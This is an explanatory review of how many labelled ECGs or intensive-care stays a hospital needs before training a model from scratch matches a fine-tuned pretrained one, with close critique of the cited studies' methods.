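Nguyen and Do tested the common assumption that pretraining always improves an ECG network. They used six architectures. Three were ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers, convolutional networks that slide short filters along the signal. The others were recurrent networks (an LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM and a GRU), which process the signal in time order and keep a memory of earlier values.

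Every network was pretrained on the labels of three datasets in turn. Its output layer was then replaced, and all its weights were fine-tuned on a different dataset. Two small datasets were used only for fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Training ECGs | Test ECGs | Labels | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | 17,441 | 2,203 | 5 | Pretraining and target |
| Georgia | 6,895 | 3,397 | 10 | Pretraining and target |
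| CPSC2018 | 4,603 | 2,268 | 9 | Pretraining and target |
| Ribeiro | 554 | 273 | 7 | Target only |
| PTB | 349 | 173 | 2 | Target only |

The score was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Nguyen and Do averaged it over the labels, giving more weight to labels that appeared on more test ECGs.

Fine-tuning clearly beat training from scratch on the two small targets, Ribeiro and PTB. On Georgia, the two methods performed about the same when averaged over the six networks. On PTB-XL, the largest target, networks pretrained on either CPSC2018 or Georgia and then fine-tuned did slightly worse on average than networks trained from scratch.

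These averages combine architectures that responded differently to pretraining. The ResNets gained from it in almost every combination, while the recurrent networks gained little and often did worse. Nguyen and Do suggest that convolutional filters learn local shapes, such as peaks and troughs, that look alike in any ECG dataset, while a recurrent network's memory is more specific to its training data. The recurrent networks also scored lower than the ResNets when trained from scratch, so a hospital would have little reason to choose them.

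The break-even size comes from a separate experiment that left out the recurrent networks. Nguyen and Do fine-tuned the three ResNets pretrained on Georgia on between 500 and 9,000 PTB-XL ECGs and tested them all on the same 2,203 ECGs. The gain over training from scratch was largest at 500 ECGs and had roughly vanished by 6,000. Below 2,000 it fluctuated, which they attributed to randomness in training. Fine-tuning still saved computing time on larger datasets. On several of the medium-sized targets, the 18-layer ResNet needed 30 to 35 passes through the data to catch up when it started from random weights.

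### Why 6,000 is probably too low

Nguyen and Do scored each network on the test set after each of its 100 passes through the training data and kept the version with the best score. This inflates the score even though, as they point out, the test ECGs never changed the weights. The inflation is larger for networks whose scores vary more from pass to pass. On PTB, with 173 test ECGs, a proportion near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03, so picking the best of 100 scores could raise a network's score by several hundredths.

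On PTB-XL, the same rule helps the from-scratch networks in another way. A network trained from random weights on 500 ECGs soon overfits, and here the 2,203 test ECGs served as a validation set more than four times the size of the training set. This was avoidable, because the version of PTB-XL used has 21,837 ECGs, and the 2,193 that were in neither the full training set nor the test set could have been used for validation.

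The learning rate probably also hurt the fine-tuned networks' performance. Nguyen and Do used 0.01 for every network, in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and say they were unable to explore other settings. Al-Masud and colleagues' benchmark used 0.001 for the new output layer and rates 10 to 100 times lower for the pretrained layers. Nguyen and Do's rate for the pretrained layers was therefore 100 to 1,000 times the benchmark's, which risks erasing what the network learned in pretraining before it could help.

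How much the learning rate matters depends on the architecture. When Al-Masud and colleagues used 0.001 throughout instead of the lower rates, ECG-JEPA's AUROC on PTB-XL fell from 0.940 to 0.779, and two other transformers, ECG-FM and HuBERT-ECG, fell to chance. ECGFounder, a convolutional network like the ResNets, scored 0.936 without the lower rates and 0.934 with them. So ResNets may tolerate a high learning rate, although that check went no higher than 0.001. For the recurrent networks, it is unclear from this study whether pretraining doesn't transfer or the settings were wrong.

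The pretraining set was also small. Georgia supplied 6,895 training ECGs, so when the target set reached 6,000, the networks had been pretrained on little more data than they were fine-tuned on. A large advantage from pretraining would be surprising at that point. This result may not apply to a hospital that downloads a model pretrained on millions of ECGs.

Most of these choices favour training from scratch, so 6,000 is more likely to be too low than too high for a hospital that carefully fine-tunes a current convolutional model. But Nguyen and Do don't report repeated runs of the learning curve, and it is noisy below 2,000 ECGs, so a single run could be off in either direction.

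### Larger pretraining sets

Weimann and Conrad used a much larger pretraining set, Icentia11K, which holds more than 630,000 hours of single-lead recordings from 11,000 patients who wore a heart monitor for up to two weeks. They pretrained an 18-layer ResNet in four ways. Three used labels for abnormal beats, heart rhythm, or heart rate, and software computed the heart-rate labels automatically. The fourth needed no labels and used the same kind of prediction task as ECG-CPC.

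They then fine-tuned the network to sort short single-lead recordings into atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), normal rhythm, other rhythms and noise. They trained on 25%, 50% or 75% of the 8,528 recordings in the target dataset, and repeated each experiment ten times with new training and validation sets. The scores are F1 averaged equally over the four classes.

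| Pretraining task | 2,130 recordings | 4,260 recordings | 6,400 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | 0.670 | 0.712 | 0.731 |
| Abnormal beats | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.779 |
| Heart rate | 0.722 | 0.749 | 0.766 |
| Heart rhythm | 0.707 | 0.727 | 0.767 |
| Future signal, no labels | 0.694 | 0.734 | 0.758 |

The network pretrained on abnormal beats did better with 2,130 recordings than the from-scratch network did with 6,400. The gain from beat pretraining fell from 0.069 to 0.048 as the training set tripled, which suggests that training from scratch would need well over 6,400 recordings to catch up. The gain from label-free pretraining was smaller but barely changed, staying between 0.022 and 0.027. Weimann and Conrad picked the best variant of each pretraining method by its score on the same test set, which slightly favours pretraining.

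*CODE-II* describes a newer, much larger pretraining set of 2.7 million ECGs from a Brazilian telehealth service. Cardiologists there label every ECG with one or more of 66 standard classes. The team pretrained a ResNet on these labels and fine-tuned it on 5%, 10% and 100% of the PTB-XL training data (about 870, 1,740 and 17,400 ECGs). They ran every experiment three times.

With all the PTB-XL training data, the pretrained network had the highest macro-AUROC in the comparison. Networks trained from scratch were competitive at that size but fell well behind at 870 and 1,740 ECGs. Averaged over all sizes and tasks, the pretrained network scored 0.907, which was 8.68% better than the same network started from random weights. The randomly initialized network therefore scored about 0.82 if the 8.68% is in percentage points, or 0.83 if it is a relative improvement.

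The average is a poor guide to the gain at any one size. It mostly describes small datasets, because ten of the sixteen settings behind it (five PTB-XL tasks at two small sizes) used 1,740 ECGs or fewer. The saving is large at 1,740 ECGs, and the pretrained network still leads at the next size tested, 17,400, which is ten times larger. The lead could become too small to matter anywhere between those two sizes.

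### Three studies with very few ECGs

Taconne and colleagues tested whether pretraining helps to screen competitive athletes for heart disease. Their dataset had 526 athletes from one centre, of whom about 168 (32%) needed further cardiac tests. They pretrained a network to separate normal from abnormal ECGs in PTB-XL, then fine-tuned it on the athletes, adding age, sex and type of sport as inputs. They evaluated it by ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the athletes, testing on the rest, and repeating until every athlete had been in a test group.

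The best pretrained configuration had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the best one trained from scratch. Each test group had only about 17 athletes who needed further tests. With so few, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.08, larger than the 0.05 gain.

The comparison also favoured pretraining. Taconne and colleagues tried 30 configurations, varying the length of pretraining (none, 10, 25 or 50 passes), the length of an initial phase with the pretrained layers frozen (0, 5 or 10 passes) and the learning rates (three pairs). A full grid would have 36 combinations, so they probably skipped the freezing phase for networks with random weights, which would leave 27 pretrained configurations and three trained from scratch. The best of 27 attempts will usually beat the best of three even when pretraining makes no difference. A gain at 470 athletes is plausible given the other studies,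 but this one adds little evidence for it.

Bickmann and colleagues simulated a small hospital by training on one tenth of PTB-XL, or about 2,200 ECGs. They trained two compact networks from scratch, XceptionTime and InceptionTime, each with fewer than half a million weights. They compared these with three pretrained models: their own CardX, a competition model from Seoul National University, and ECG-FM. For the pretrained models they trained only the output layer. Averaged over nine comparisons, mostly on ECGs from other hospitals, the F1 scores were:

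| Model | Training on the target ECGs | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | From scratch | 0.567 |
| XceptionTime | From scratch | 0.562 |
| CardX | Output layer only | 0.540 |
| Seoul model | Output layer only | 0.445 |
| ECG-FM | Output layer only | 0.359 |

This is a fair warning about head-only tuning, but it is little evidence about full fine-tuning. In Al-Masud and colleagues' benchmark, ECG-FM had an AUROC of 0.902 on the Ningbo dataset with only a new linear layer, and 0.971 with full fine-tuning. ECGFounder's scores on the same dataset were 0.970 and 0.974. The result of a head-only comparison therefore depends heavily on which pretrained model the hospital picks.

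The same team got the opposite result in a smaller experiment with a different design. Cardiologists at Münster labelled 480 emergency ECGs by whether the patient needed a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, and the team kept 96 of them for testing. XceptionTime had an F1 of 0.688 when trained from scratch on the other 384, and 0.750 when pretrained on 17,420 PTB-XL ECGs and then fine-tuned. With 96 test ECGs, that difference could be due to chance, but it is about the size one would expect from the other studies.

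### Nine datasets of adult ECGs

Al-Masud and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, because they fine-tuned the same models on nine datasets of very different sizes. In each, the task was to reproduce cardiologists' readings of the ECG. Some of the models had been pretrained on recordings from these datasets, without the labels. ECG-FM, for instance, was pretrained on six of the nine. ECGFounder and ECG-CPC are safer to compare with the S4 baseline because both were pretrained on a separate collection, the 10.7 million ECGs of the Harvard-Emory database.

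| Dataset | ECGs | Labels | ECGs per label | AUROC of S4 | Gain of ECGFounder | Gain of ECG-CPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB | 549 | 22 | 25 | 0.654 | +0.002 | +0.048 |
| CPSC-Extra | 3,441 | 33 | 104 | 0.852 | +0.054 | +0.046 |
| CPSC2018 | 6,867 | 9 | 763 | 0.962 | +0.004 | +0.007 |
| Georgia | 10,286 | 50 | 206 | 0.903 | +0.017 | +0.010 |
| Chapman | 10,646 | 42 | 253 | 0.963 | +0.005 | −0.001 |
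| PTB-XL | 21,799 | 71 | 307 | 0.941 | −0.007 | +0.008 |
| SPH | 25,770 | 35 | 736 | 0.981 | +0.002 | 0.000 |
| Ningbo | 34,808 | 68 | 512 | 0.972 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| CODE-15% | 345,109 | 6 | 57,518 | 0.990 | −0.003 | −0.001 |

S4 ranked significantly below the best pretrained models on every dataset up to the size of Chapman, and tied for first on SPH, Ningbo and CODE-15%. On PTB-XL, ECG-CPC beat S4 at predicting all 71 labels, but S4 tied for first with the labels grouped into 23 or 5 classes. The dataset sizes include the ECGs held back for validation and testing. If 80% of each dataset went to training, the break-even size is between about 8,500 training ECGs (Chapman) and 20,600 (SPH).

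Results on PTB, the smallest dataset, are too noisy to support many conclusions. The ten models' AUROCs for arterial hypertension ranged from 0.35 to 0.92, so the test set must have contained very few patients with that label. A hospital with 500 ECGs and 22 diagnoses also couldn't tell a good model from a bad one.

The nine datasets also differ in country, devices and labels, so this is a weaker test than a learning curve on a single dataset. But a flaw in one dataset can't produce the whole pattern.

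### Outcomes and acute care

Most pretrained models did no better than S4 when Al-Masud and colleagues tested them on predicting what would happen to the patient, rather than on reading the ECG. The data for these prediction tasks came from emergency patients in MIMIC-IV-ECG, a public collection. The table gives AUROCs for S4 and for the three pretrained models that did best overall on these tasks or on reading adult ECGs.

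| Task | ECGs with a positive label | S4 | ECGFounder | ECG-FM | ECG-CPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac discharge diagnoses | 114,355 | 0.780 | 0.768 | 0.775 | 0.781 |
| Non-cardiac discharge diagnoses | 178,163 | 0.714 | 0.701 | 0.719 | 0.719 |
| Clinical deterioration | 5,577 | 0.756 | 0.717 | 0.767 | 0.764 |
| Mortality | 17,639 | 0.793 | 0.810 | 0.811 | 0.803 |
| Intensive care admission | 18,690 | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.753 |

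For cardiac discharge diagnoses, seven of the eight pretrained models were significantly worse than S4, and ECG-CPC tied with it. For non-cardiac diagnoses, ECG-FM and ECG-CPC beat S4 by 0.005, and the other six scored below it. Al-Masud and colleagues write that no pretrained model significantly exceeded S4 on acute care, though they rank ECGFounder, ECG-FM and ECG-CPC ahead of it on intensive care admission, by at most 0.008.

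The 5,577 ECGs counted for deterioration are only those followed by such an event. S4 learned from far more ECGs than that, because the team trained one network on all the discharge and acute-care labels together. The results show that pretraining adds little when a hospital has roughly 100,000 or more ECGs with outcome labels, but they don't show what would happen with 5,577 ECGs in total.

### Nearness to the pretraining labels

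Dataset size can't fully explain ECGFounder's poor results on outcomes. It trailed S4 by 0.012 on cardiac discharge diagnoses and 0.013 on non-cardiac ones, but by only 0.003 on CODE-15%, even though that dataset is larger than either of the others. Al-Masud and colleagues suggest that the pretraining labels are the reason. ECGFounder learned to predict 150 findings that appear on an ECG report, and a discharge diagnosis such as kidney failure has little in common with them.

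ECG-CPC learned from the same 10.7 million ECGs as ECGFounder but without labels, and it did better on tasks other than ECG reading. On the echocardiogram findings in EchoNext, ECG-CPC beat S4 by 0.012, while ECGFounder was 0.002 behind S4. ECG-CPC and ECGFounder also have different architectures, so the difference may not be due to the training method alone.

Weimann and Conrad's results show the same effect with one architecture. They pretrained a network to classify heart rate as slow, normal or fast, then fine-tuned it on two more datasets. On PTB-XL's rhythm labels, which include fast and slow heart rhythms, this pretraining raised the AUROC from 0.942 to 0.965, the best result of the four pretraining tasks. On CPSC2018, where the labels are mostly conduction faults, extra beats and changes in wave shape, the pretrained network scored 0.951, no better than the 0.954 from training from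 scratch.

Pretraining on a wider range of labels helps for the same reason, because the range is more likely to include something close to the hospital's task. *CODE-II* reports only limited gains from pretraining comparable networks on an older Brazilian dataset with six labels, and attributes its own larger gains to its 66 classes. The estimates by Li and colleagues agree, since the number of labels saved by pretraining grew much faster on tasks close to the pretraining labels than on EchoNext.

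Similarity to the pretraining labels doesn't always raise the break-even size. Tasks close to those labels, such as recognising a bundle branch block, are often easy, and a compact network learns them from a few thousand ECGs. On CPSC2018, S4 had an AUROC of 0.962 with fewer than 7,000 ECGs, which left little room for pretrained models to do better. Pretraining helps most on tasks that resemble the pretraining labels but have few examples in the hospital's own data.

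### Rare conditions

In the nine adult datasets, the gain follows the number of ECGs per label more closely than the total number of ECGs. CPSC2018 has fewer ECGs than Georgia, but it has nine labels to Georgia's 50. ECGFounder's gain was 0.004 on CPSC2018 and 0.017 on Georgia. ECGs per label is a crude measure, because a few labels usually account for most of the ECGs, but it helps explain why the total can be misleading.

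Failing to learn a single label can lower a network's macro-AUROC a lot. On CPSC-Extra, ECGFounder had an AUROC of 0.990 after fine-tuning for atrial tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's upper chambers. The same network trained from random weights scored 0.516, about chance. That label alone accounts for about a sixth of the difference in macro-AUROC between the two networks over all 33 labels.

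Nguyen and Do, by contrast, sorted PTB-XL's labels into five broad groups and weighted the common ones most heavily, so a network that failed on every rare condition would score only slightly lower. Their break-even size therefore applies to common findings, and they list the lack of results for individual labels as a limitation.

How many positive cases a model needs also depends on how distinctive the condition is. The *CODE-II* network, trained on the full Brazilian dataset, had only 23 training ECGs with dextrocardia, in which the heart lies on the right side of the chest and parts of the ECG are reversed. It still detected the condition with an AUROC of 0.998, according to the paper's supplement. For sinus pause, a brief stop in the heartbeat, it had 42 training ECGs and an AUROC of 0.833. Both test groups had about 20 patients, so the figure for sinus pause is uncertain.

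The choice of measure matters for rare conditions too. The team trained its network from scratch on samples of 1,000 to 1,050,000 patients. Macro-AUROC rose steeply up to about 15,000 patients and slowly after that, from 0.951 on a public subset of 15,000 to 0.978 on the full dataset. Macro-AUPRC rose from 0.410 to 0.561 between the same two datasets, because the larger one contained more rare cases. A from-scratch model that has nearly caught up in AUROC may therefore still be far behind in AUPRC.

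Even the figure of 15,000 depends on how the team chose the patients. The full dataset has 29 ECGs with dextrocardia, or one in 94,000, so a random sample of 15,000 would usually have none. The public subset has 12, so the team evidently picked rare cases on purpose. A hospital that labels its next 15,000 ECGs will not have that advantage.

### The baseline and the margin

Whether fine-tuning beats training from scratch can depend on which network is trained from scratch, even on the same data. ECGFounder uses a convolutional network called Net1D, which Al-Masud and colleagues also trained from random weights. On cardiac discharge diagnoses, fine-tuned ECGFounder beat that network by 0.021 but trailed S4, also trained from scratch, by 0.012. The break-even size is therefore larger than this dataset (more than 114,000 ECGs) if the baseline is Net1D, but smaller if it is S4.

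In Weimann and Conrad's experiments with 6,400 recordings, replacing an 18-layer ResNet with a 34-layer one raised the from-scratch F1 from 0.731 to 0.764 and cut the gain from beat pretraining from 0.048 to 0.030. The 34-layer network trained from scratch also beat the 18-layer one pretrained without labels, which scored 0.758. With 50 layers, the from-scratch score fell to 0.708 and the gain rose to 0.067. The measured gain from pretraining therefore depends on how well the from-scratch network suits the dataset.

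That makes the figures in the first table hard to compare, because the baseline is the same network trained from random weights in four of its seven rows and a different design in the other three.

Researchers also rarely say how small a gap counts as catching up. In Al-Masud and colleagues' fitted curves for EchoNext, ECGFounder's lead over S4 falls below 0.01 in AUROC at about 2,200 labelled ECGs and below 0.005 at about 5,700, but never quite reaches zero. Nguyen and Do judged parity from a visibly noisy plot, which amounts to a tolerance of perhaps 0.01. With a stricter tolerance, they would have reported that more labelled ECGs were needed to reach parity.

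## How many patients does an intensive care unit need?

In intensive care, patients are usually scarcer than labels. Hospitals already record which patients died, and software can work out most organ-failure labels from stored measurements, so nobody has to read each record. But a single unit admits only a few thousand patients a year, and most of them survive. Studies count stays, or admissions to the unit, and one patient can have several. MIMIC-III, a public dataset from a Boston hospital, has 61,532 stays from 46,476 patients.

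### How a stay differs from a waveform

Unlike an ECG, an intensive care record has no fixed sampling rate. Staff may test a patient's blood lactate twice a day or not at all, so researchers first place the measurements on a time grid. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (Jagd, DeVries and Winther, 2025) uses a grid with a row for each of 48 variables and a column for each hour, or 1,152 cells for the first day of a stay. It fills an empty cell with the last measured value or, if there was none, with the average over the training patients. A separate flag marks which values were measured.

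The flags themselves are informative. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they worry about a patient's circulation, so the existence of a result can indicate how ill the patient is. Testing also depends on the hospital's habits, and the existence of a result is not informative at a hospital that tests everyone every morning.

Treatments cause a similar problem. Norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, can make a patient in shock look stable on the monitor. Without drug data, a network can't distinguish that patient from a healthy one with the same reading. But hospitals record drugs in very different ways. Burger and colleagues matched 41 entries to norepinephrine in eICU, a dataset from 208 US hospitals, and only one in the Amsterdam dataset. Earlier work had suggested that adding drug data makes predictions worse, and Burger and colleagues point out that few researchers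 have looked into why. Jagd and colleagues left drugs out.

The share of positive labels also differs between hospitals. In Burger and colleagues' collection, 14% of the labels for respiratory failure within 24 hours are positive in eICU, compared with 54% in the data from Salzburg. A model trained on one of these datasets could give risk estimates that are far too high or too low on the other.

### Forecasting as pretraining

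Jagd and colleagues tested whether pretraining reduces the number of stays needed to predict death in hospital. They used a small transformer, with about a million weights, that compares each measurement with the same variable at other hours and with the other variables at the same hour.

For pretraining, they picked a random moment at least 12 hours into a stay and trained the network to forecast all 48 variables over the next two hours. Most of those values don't exist, because nobody took the measurement, so the error covers only the ones that do:

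$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t,d} M_{itd}\,\big(\hat{X}_{itd} - X_{itd}\big)^2$$

Here $X_{itd}$ is the value of variable $d$ at hour $t$ of stay $i$, $\hat{X}_{itd}$ is the forecast, and $M_{itd}$ is 1 if staff measured the value and 0 if they didn't.

The team had three public datasets. It pretrained on two of them and used the third as the target, in all three combinations.

| Target dataset | Pretraining datasets | Pretraining stays | Deaths in the target |
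|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (Boston, 2001–2008) | MIMIC-IV and eICU | 273,000 | 11.9% |
| MIMIC-IV (Boston, 2008–2019) | MIMIC-III and eICU | 227,000 | 7.3% |
| eICU (208 US hospitals, 2014–2015) | MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV | 100,000 | 5.5% |

On the target dataset, the network predicted from the first 24 hours of a stay whether the patient would die in the hospital. Jagd and colleagues trained on between 100 and 9,506 stays and drew five random subsets at each size, keeping the share of deaths constant. They compared full fine-tuning, head-only tuning and the same network trained from scratch. Each cell below gives the average AUPRC for the three approaches in that order.

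| Target stays | MIMIC-III: full / head / scratch | MIMIC-IV: full / head / scratch | eICU: full / head / scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.097 / 0.258 / 0.154 | 0.125 / 0.049 / 0.089 | 0.072 / 0.142 / 0.108 |
| 500 | 0.087 / 0.304 / 0.240 | 0.240 / 0.239 / 0.226 | 0.235 / 0.234 / 0.168 |
| 1,000 | 0.362 / 0.340 / 0.276 | 0.290 / 0.270 / 0.261 | 0.284 / 0.254 / 0.209 |
| 3,000 | 0.403 / 0.384 / 0.319 | 0.366 / 0.302 / 0.322 | 0.323 / 0.284 / 0.280 |
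| 5,000 | 0.419 / 0.390 / 0.363 | 0.381 / 0.313 / 0.350 | 0.339 / 0.291 / 0.301 |
| 9,000 | 0.436 / 0.401 / 0.371 | 0.388 / 0.322 / 0.384 | 0.352 / 0.295 / 0.316 |

With 1,000 or more stays, full fine-tuning had the highest AUPRC on all three targets. On MIMIC-III, the network fine-tuned on 1,000 stays matched the one trained from scratch on 5,000. Interpolation between the tested sizes suggests that matching it from scratch would take about 3,300 stays on eICU and 2,100 on MIMIC-IV. The label efficiency ratios are therefore about 0.2 on MIMIC-III, 0.3 on eICU and 0.5 on MIMIC-IV.

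The break-even size also varies by target. On MIMIC-IV, the lead of full fine-tuning fell from 0.044 at 3,000 stays to 0.003 at 9,000, which is smaller than the spread between random subsets. At 9,000 stays, the lead was still 0.065 on MIMIC-III and 0.036 on eICU, and the experiment stopped at 9,506. That was apparently the whole MIMIC-III training set, because the five random subsets of that size gave identical results.

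### Why full fine-tuning collapsed with 100 stays

On MIMIC-III, full fine-tuning with 100 or 500 stays gave an AUPRC below the chance level of 0.119. The AUROCs were 0.409 and 0.353, also below chance. The AUROC varied by only 0.001 to 0.002 between the five subsets, which suggests that the labels had hardly any influence on the network. Overfitting should have produced more variation, because the subsets contained different patients.

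The training settings point to the same explanation. Jagd and colleagues list one learning rate and one batch size (the number of stays used for each weight update) for each target and approach, regardless of training set size. The next table shows all six combinations at 100 stays.

| Target and layers trained | Learning rate | Updates per pass | AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
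| MIMIC-III, all layers | 0.00009 | 2 | 0.409 | 0.001 |
| eICU, all layers | 0.0005 | 2 | 0.479 | 0.002 |
| MIMIC-IV, all layers | 0.0007 | 5 | 0.580 | 0.077 |
| MIMIC-IV, output layer | 0.005 | 2 | 0.307 | 0.002 |
| eICU, output layer | 0.007 | 5 | 0.641 | 0.038 |
| MIMIC-III, output layer | 0.01 | 2 | 0.661 | 0.053 |

The failures with almost no spread occurred in the combinations with the smallest learning rates and the fewest updates, including head-only tuning on MIMIC-IV. The team kept its pretraining settings except for the batch size and learning rate. For the MIMIC-III target, those settings stop training when the error has not improved by at least 0.005 in ten passes, which is only 20 updates with 100 stays. Most likely, training stopped before the new output layer, which starts from random weights, had learned anything. Such a layer ranks patients arbitrarily, so its score can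 easily fall below 0.5.

The results at other training-set sizes are consistent with this. On eICU, where the learning rate was more than five times higher than on MIMIC-III, full fine-tuning recovered at 500 stays, with an AUROC of 0.778. On MIMIC-III, it recovered at 1,000 stays, where each pass through the data had 16 updates.

The collapse is weak evidence against fully fine-tuning a network on 100 stays, because more updates or a higher learning rate for the output layer might have prevented it. It is stronger evidence that settings chosen for thousands of stays can fail on a hundred. Staff at a small unit might not notice the failure, because 100 stays include only about 12 deaths at MIMIC-III's rate and five or six at eICU's. With so few deaths in the validation set, a useless network and a mediocre one can get similar scores.

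### Where head-only tuning falls behind

With 100 stays from MIMIC-III, tuning only the pretrained model's head gave an AUPRC of 0.258, against 0.154 for a network trained from scratch, and it remained better up to 9,506 stays. The network trained from scratch had overtaken it by 3,000 stays on MIMIC-IV and by 5,000 on eICU.

Freezing the pretrained network limits the benefit of more data. The network learned its features by forecasting the next two hours, and a new output layer can only reweight them. If predicting death days later needs a pattern that those forecasts didn't, training the output layer on more local stays won't add it. On MIMIC-IV, increasing the number of stays from 3,000 to 9,000 raised AUPRC by 0.020 for head-only tuning and by 0.062 for training from scratch.

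Pretraining size can't fully explain the difference between targets. Jagd and colleagues attribute the difference to it because MIMIC-III had the largest pretraining set. But the pretraining set for MIMIC-IV was more than twice as large as the one for eICU, yet head-only tuning trailed training from scratch by 0.062 on MIMIC-IV at 9,000 stays and by only 0.021 on eICU.

Head-only tuning had a lower AUROC than training from scratch at every size on both MIMIC-IV and eICU, so the crossover at 3,000 to 5,000 stays exists only for AUPRC. AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. The frozen features were therefore good at picking out the sickest patients but worse at ordering everyone else. The better model for a unit depends on whether the unit wants to flag a few patients or sort all of them.

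### Is MIMIC-III an unseen dataset?

The paper's abstract describes the target as "distinct from the training sources", which is true of the patients. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap from 2008 to 2012, so Jagd and colleagues used only the MIMIC-III records from 2001 to 2008 and removed anyone who appears in MIMIC-IV.

Both datasets come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. With MIMIC-III as the target, the network that did best had already been trained on 73,000 later stays at the same hospital. So this result is probably too optimistic for a hospital that downloads a model built elsewhere.

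However, the older Boston data do seem to be a real test, but more of a change in time and recording systems than of a change of hospital. When Jagd and colleagues trained a network on MIMIC-III alone, its AUROC fell by 0.041 to 0.048 on the other two datasets. The drop was about as large on newer records from the same hospital as on records from 208 other hospitals.

eICU is the only one of the three targets with no known hospital in common with its pretraining data. The gain there was 0.075 in AUPRC at 1,000 stays and 0.036 at 9,000, so the benefit doesn't depend on sharing a hospital. But a random 1,000 stays from eICU average about five from each hospital. They don't resemble 1,000 consecutive admissions to one unit, which would share the same devices, staff and treatment habits. The experiment therefore comes closer to a regional network pooling its data than to a single hospital adapting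 a model.

The from-scratch baselines are a bigger weakness because a hospital wouldn't choose either of them. One was the same transformer with random weights, and the other was a plain transformer that scored much lower. Jagd and colleagues also acknowledge that their mortality scores are lower than those in similar studies, especially for AUPRC, and that they didn't try techniques for raising them.

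### The HiRID experiment and the tree baseline

Burger and colleagues compared networks with gradient-boosted trees, a baseline that Jagd and colleagues lacked. This method builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Researchers summarise the time series for the trees, so no network is needed to interpret it. For each measurement, Burger and colleagues calculated the average, spread, slope, extremes and share of missing values over the past 8, 24 and 72 hours. On most of the tasks, trees with these features beat every network.

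The target was HiRID, a Swiss dataset with 33,558 usable stays. They pretrained two recurrent networks, a GRU and the newer Mamba, on all the other datasets, using labels for the same task. They then fine-tuned these networks on increasing numbers of HiRID stays, updating either all the weights or only the output layer. The baselines were a GRU, Mamba and boosted trees trained from scratch on the same stays.

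Unlike in the mortality task, the model makes a new prediction every five minutes, for example whether the patient's circulation will fail within eight hours, and each prediction has its own label. One day in the unit can therefore supply up to 288 labels, although neighbouring ones are almost identical. Jagd and colleagues had one label per stay, so their counts of stays can't be compared directly with those in this experiment.

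Burger and colleagues report that the fine-tuned networks beat the networks trained from scratch up to tens of thousands of admissions. The fine-tuned GRU matched or beat boosted trees both below and above 10,000 admissions. Their plots for respiratory and kidney failure show the same pattern. They conclude that small and medium-sized studies should start from models trained on public data.

Their main benchmark shows how much local data could help. It gives AUROCs for models trained without any HiRID data and for models trained only on HiRID's full training set.

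| Task on HiRID | GRU trained elsewhere | Trees trained elsewhere | GRU trained on HiRID | Trees trained on HiRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration within 24 hours | 0.919 | 0.928 | 0.946 | 0.945 |
| Circulatory failure within 8 hours | 0.907 | 0.915 | 0.923 | 0.926 |
| Respiratory failure within 24 hours | 0.759 | 0.757 | 0.772 | 0.781 |
| Kidney failure within 48 hours | 0.923 | 0.932 | 0.923 | 0.937 |

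For kidney failure, a GRU trained without any HiRID patients had the same AUROC as one trained on all of the HiRID training data. On the other three tasks, the locally trained GRU's AUROC was higher by 0.013 to 0.027. A unit that skipped local training would therefore lose fairly little AUROC, but AUROC doesn't measure whether its risk estimates would be accurate.

Trees can also benefit from other hospitals' data. When Burger and colleagues trained them on all the datasets, including HiRID, the trees' AUROC was 0.002 to 0.006 higher than with HiRID alone, and they slightly outperformed the pooled GRU on all four tasks. Training trees on the pooled data is therefore a strong option for a hospital that can get the public data itself, and it needs no fine-tuning.

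The experiment has two main limitations. Pretraining used the same kind of label as the target task, which is the most favourable case, as the ECG results showed. HiRID also resembles the other European datasets, so the model had learned from similar hospitals.

Two unusual datasets gave very different results. The first, from Zigong in China, covers 2,525 usable stays of patients with infections. Boosted trees trained only on Zigong patients predicted deterioration there with an AUROC of 0.922, while trees trained on all the other datasets scored 0.724. Adding the other hospitals' data to the Zigong data lowered the score to 0.803. The second dataset covers Chinese children with an average age under one year. Trees trained on it scored 0.903 on the same task, and trees trained elsewhere scored 0.796.

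Burger and colleagues didn't fine-tune on either dataset, so pretraining might still have helped there. But for a unit whose patients or labels differ from those in the public collections, about 2,500 local stays were more useful than hundreds of thousands from elsewhere. In the Zigong data, 43% of the deterioration labels are positive, compared with 5% to 10% in the other datasets, so part of the gap may come from how the hospital recorded the outcome.

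### What ICareFM's developers report

*A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (Burger, Chopard and colleagues, 2025) introduced ICareFM, which the Zurich group built on the earlier data collection. With this model, the group moved from task-specific labels to self-supervised pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the time until events in the record. The training data covered 650,000 stays and more than a billion measurements. The paper reports that ICareFM is more data-efficient than conventional models and can make predictions for new hospitals and new tasks without further training.

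Moritz Fuchs, a co-author of the paper, and his colleagues tested the model at Robert Bosch Krankenhaus, a hospital in Stuttgart, according to CAIM (2026), a medical AI centre in Vienna that announced a talk by Fuchs in August. They measured "local patient equivalence", the number of locally labelled patients a hospital's own model needs to match ICareFM, on seven prediction tasks. There, an adapted ICareFM beat local models trained on more than 60,000 stays.

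If that holds, the break-even size at this hospital is above 60,000 stays, the highest figure in the intensive care literature. The announcement is only a summary, though, and omits the size of the lead, the type of local model, and the number of Stuttgart stays used to adapt ICareFM. The type of local model matters because boosted trees would be much harder to beat than a network trained from scratch. Without the number of stays, nobody can calculate a label efficiency ratio. The result would show that a small unit could do without a large dataset if adaptation used only 500 stays, but if it used all 60,000, it would show only that pretraining adds accuracy to a large dataset.

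### Units with almost no local data

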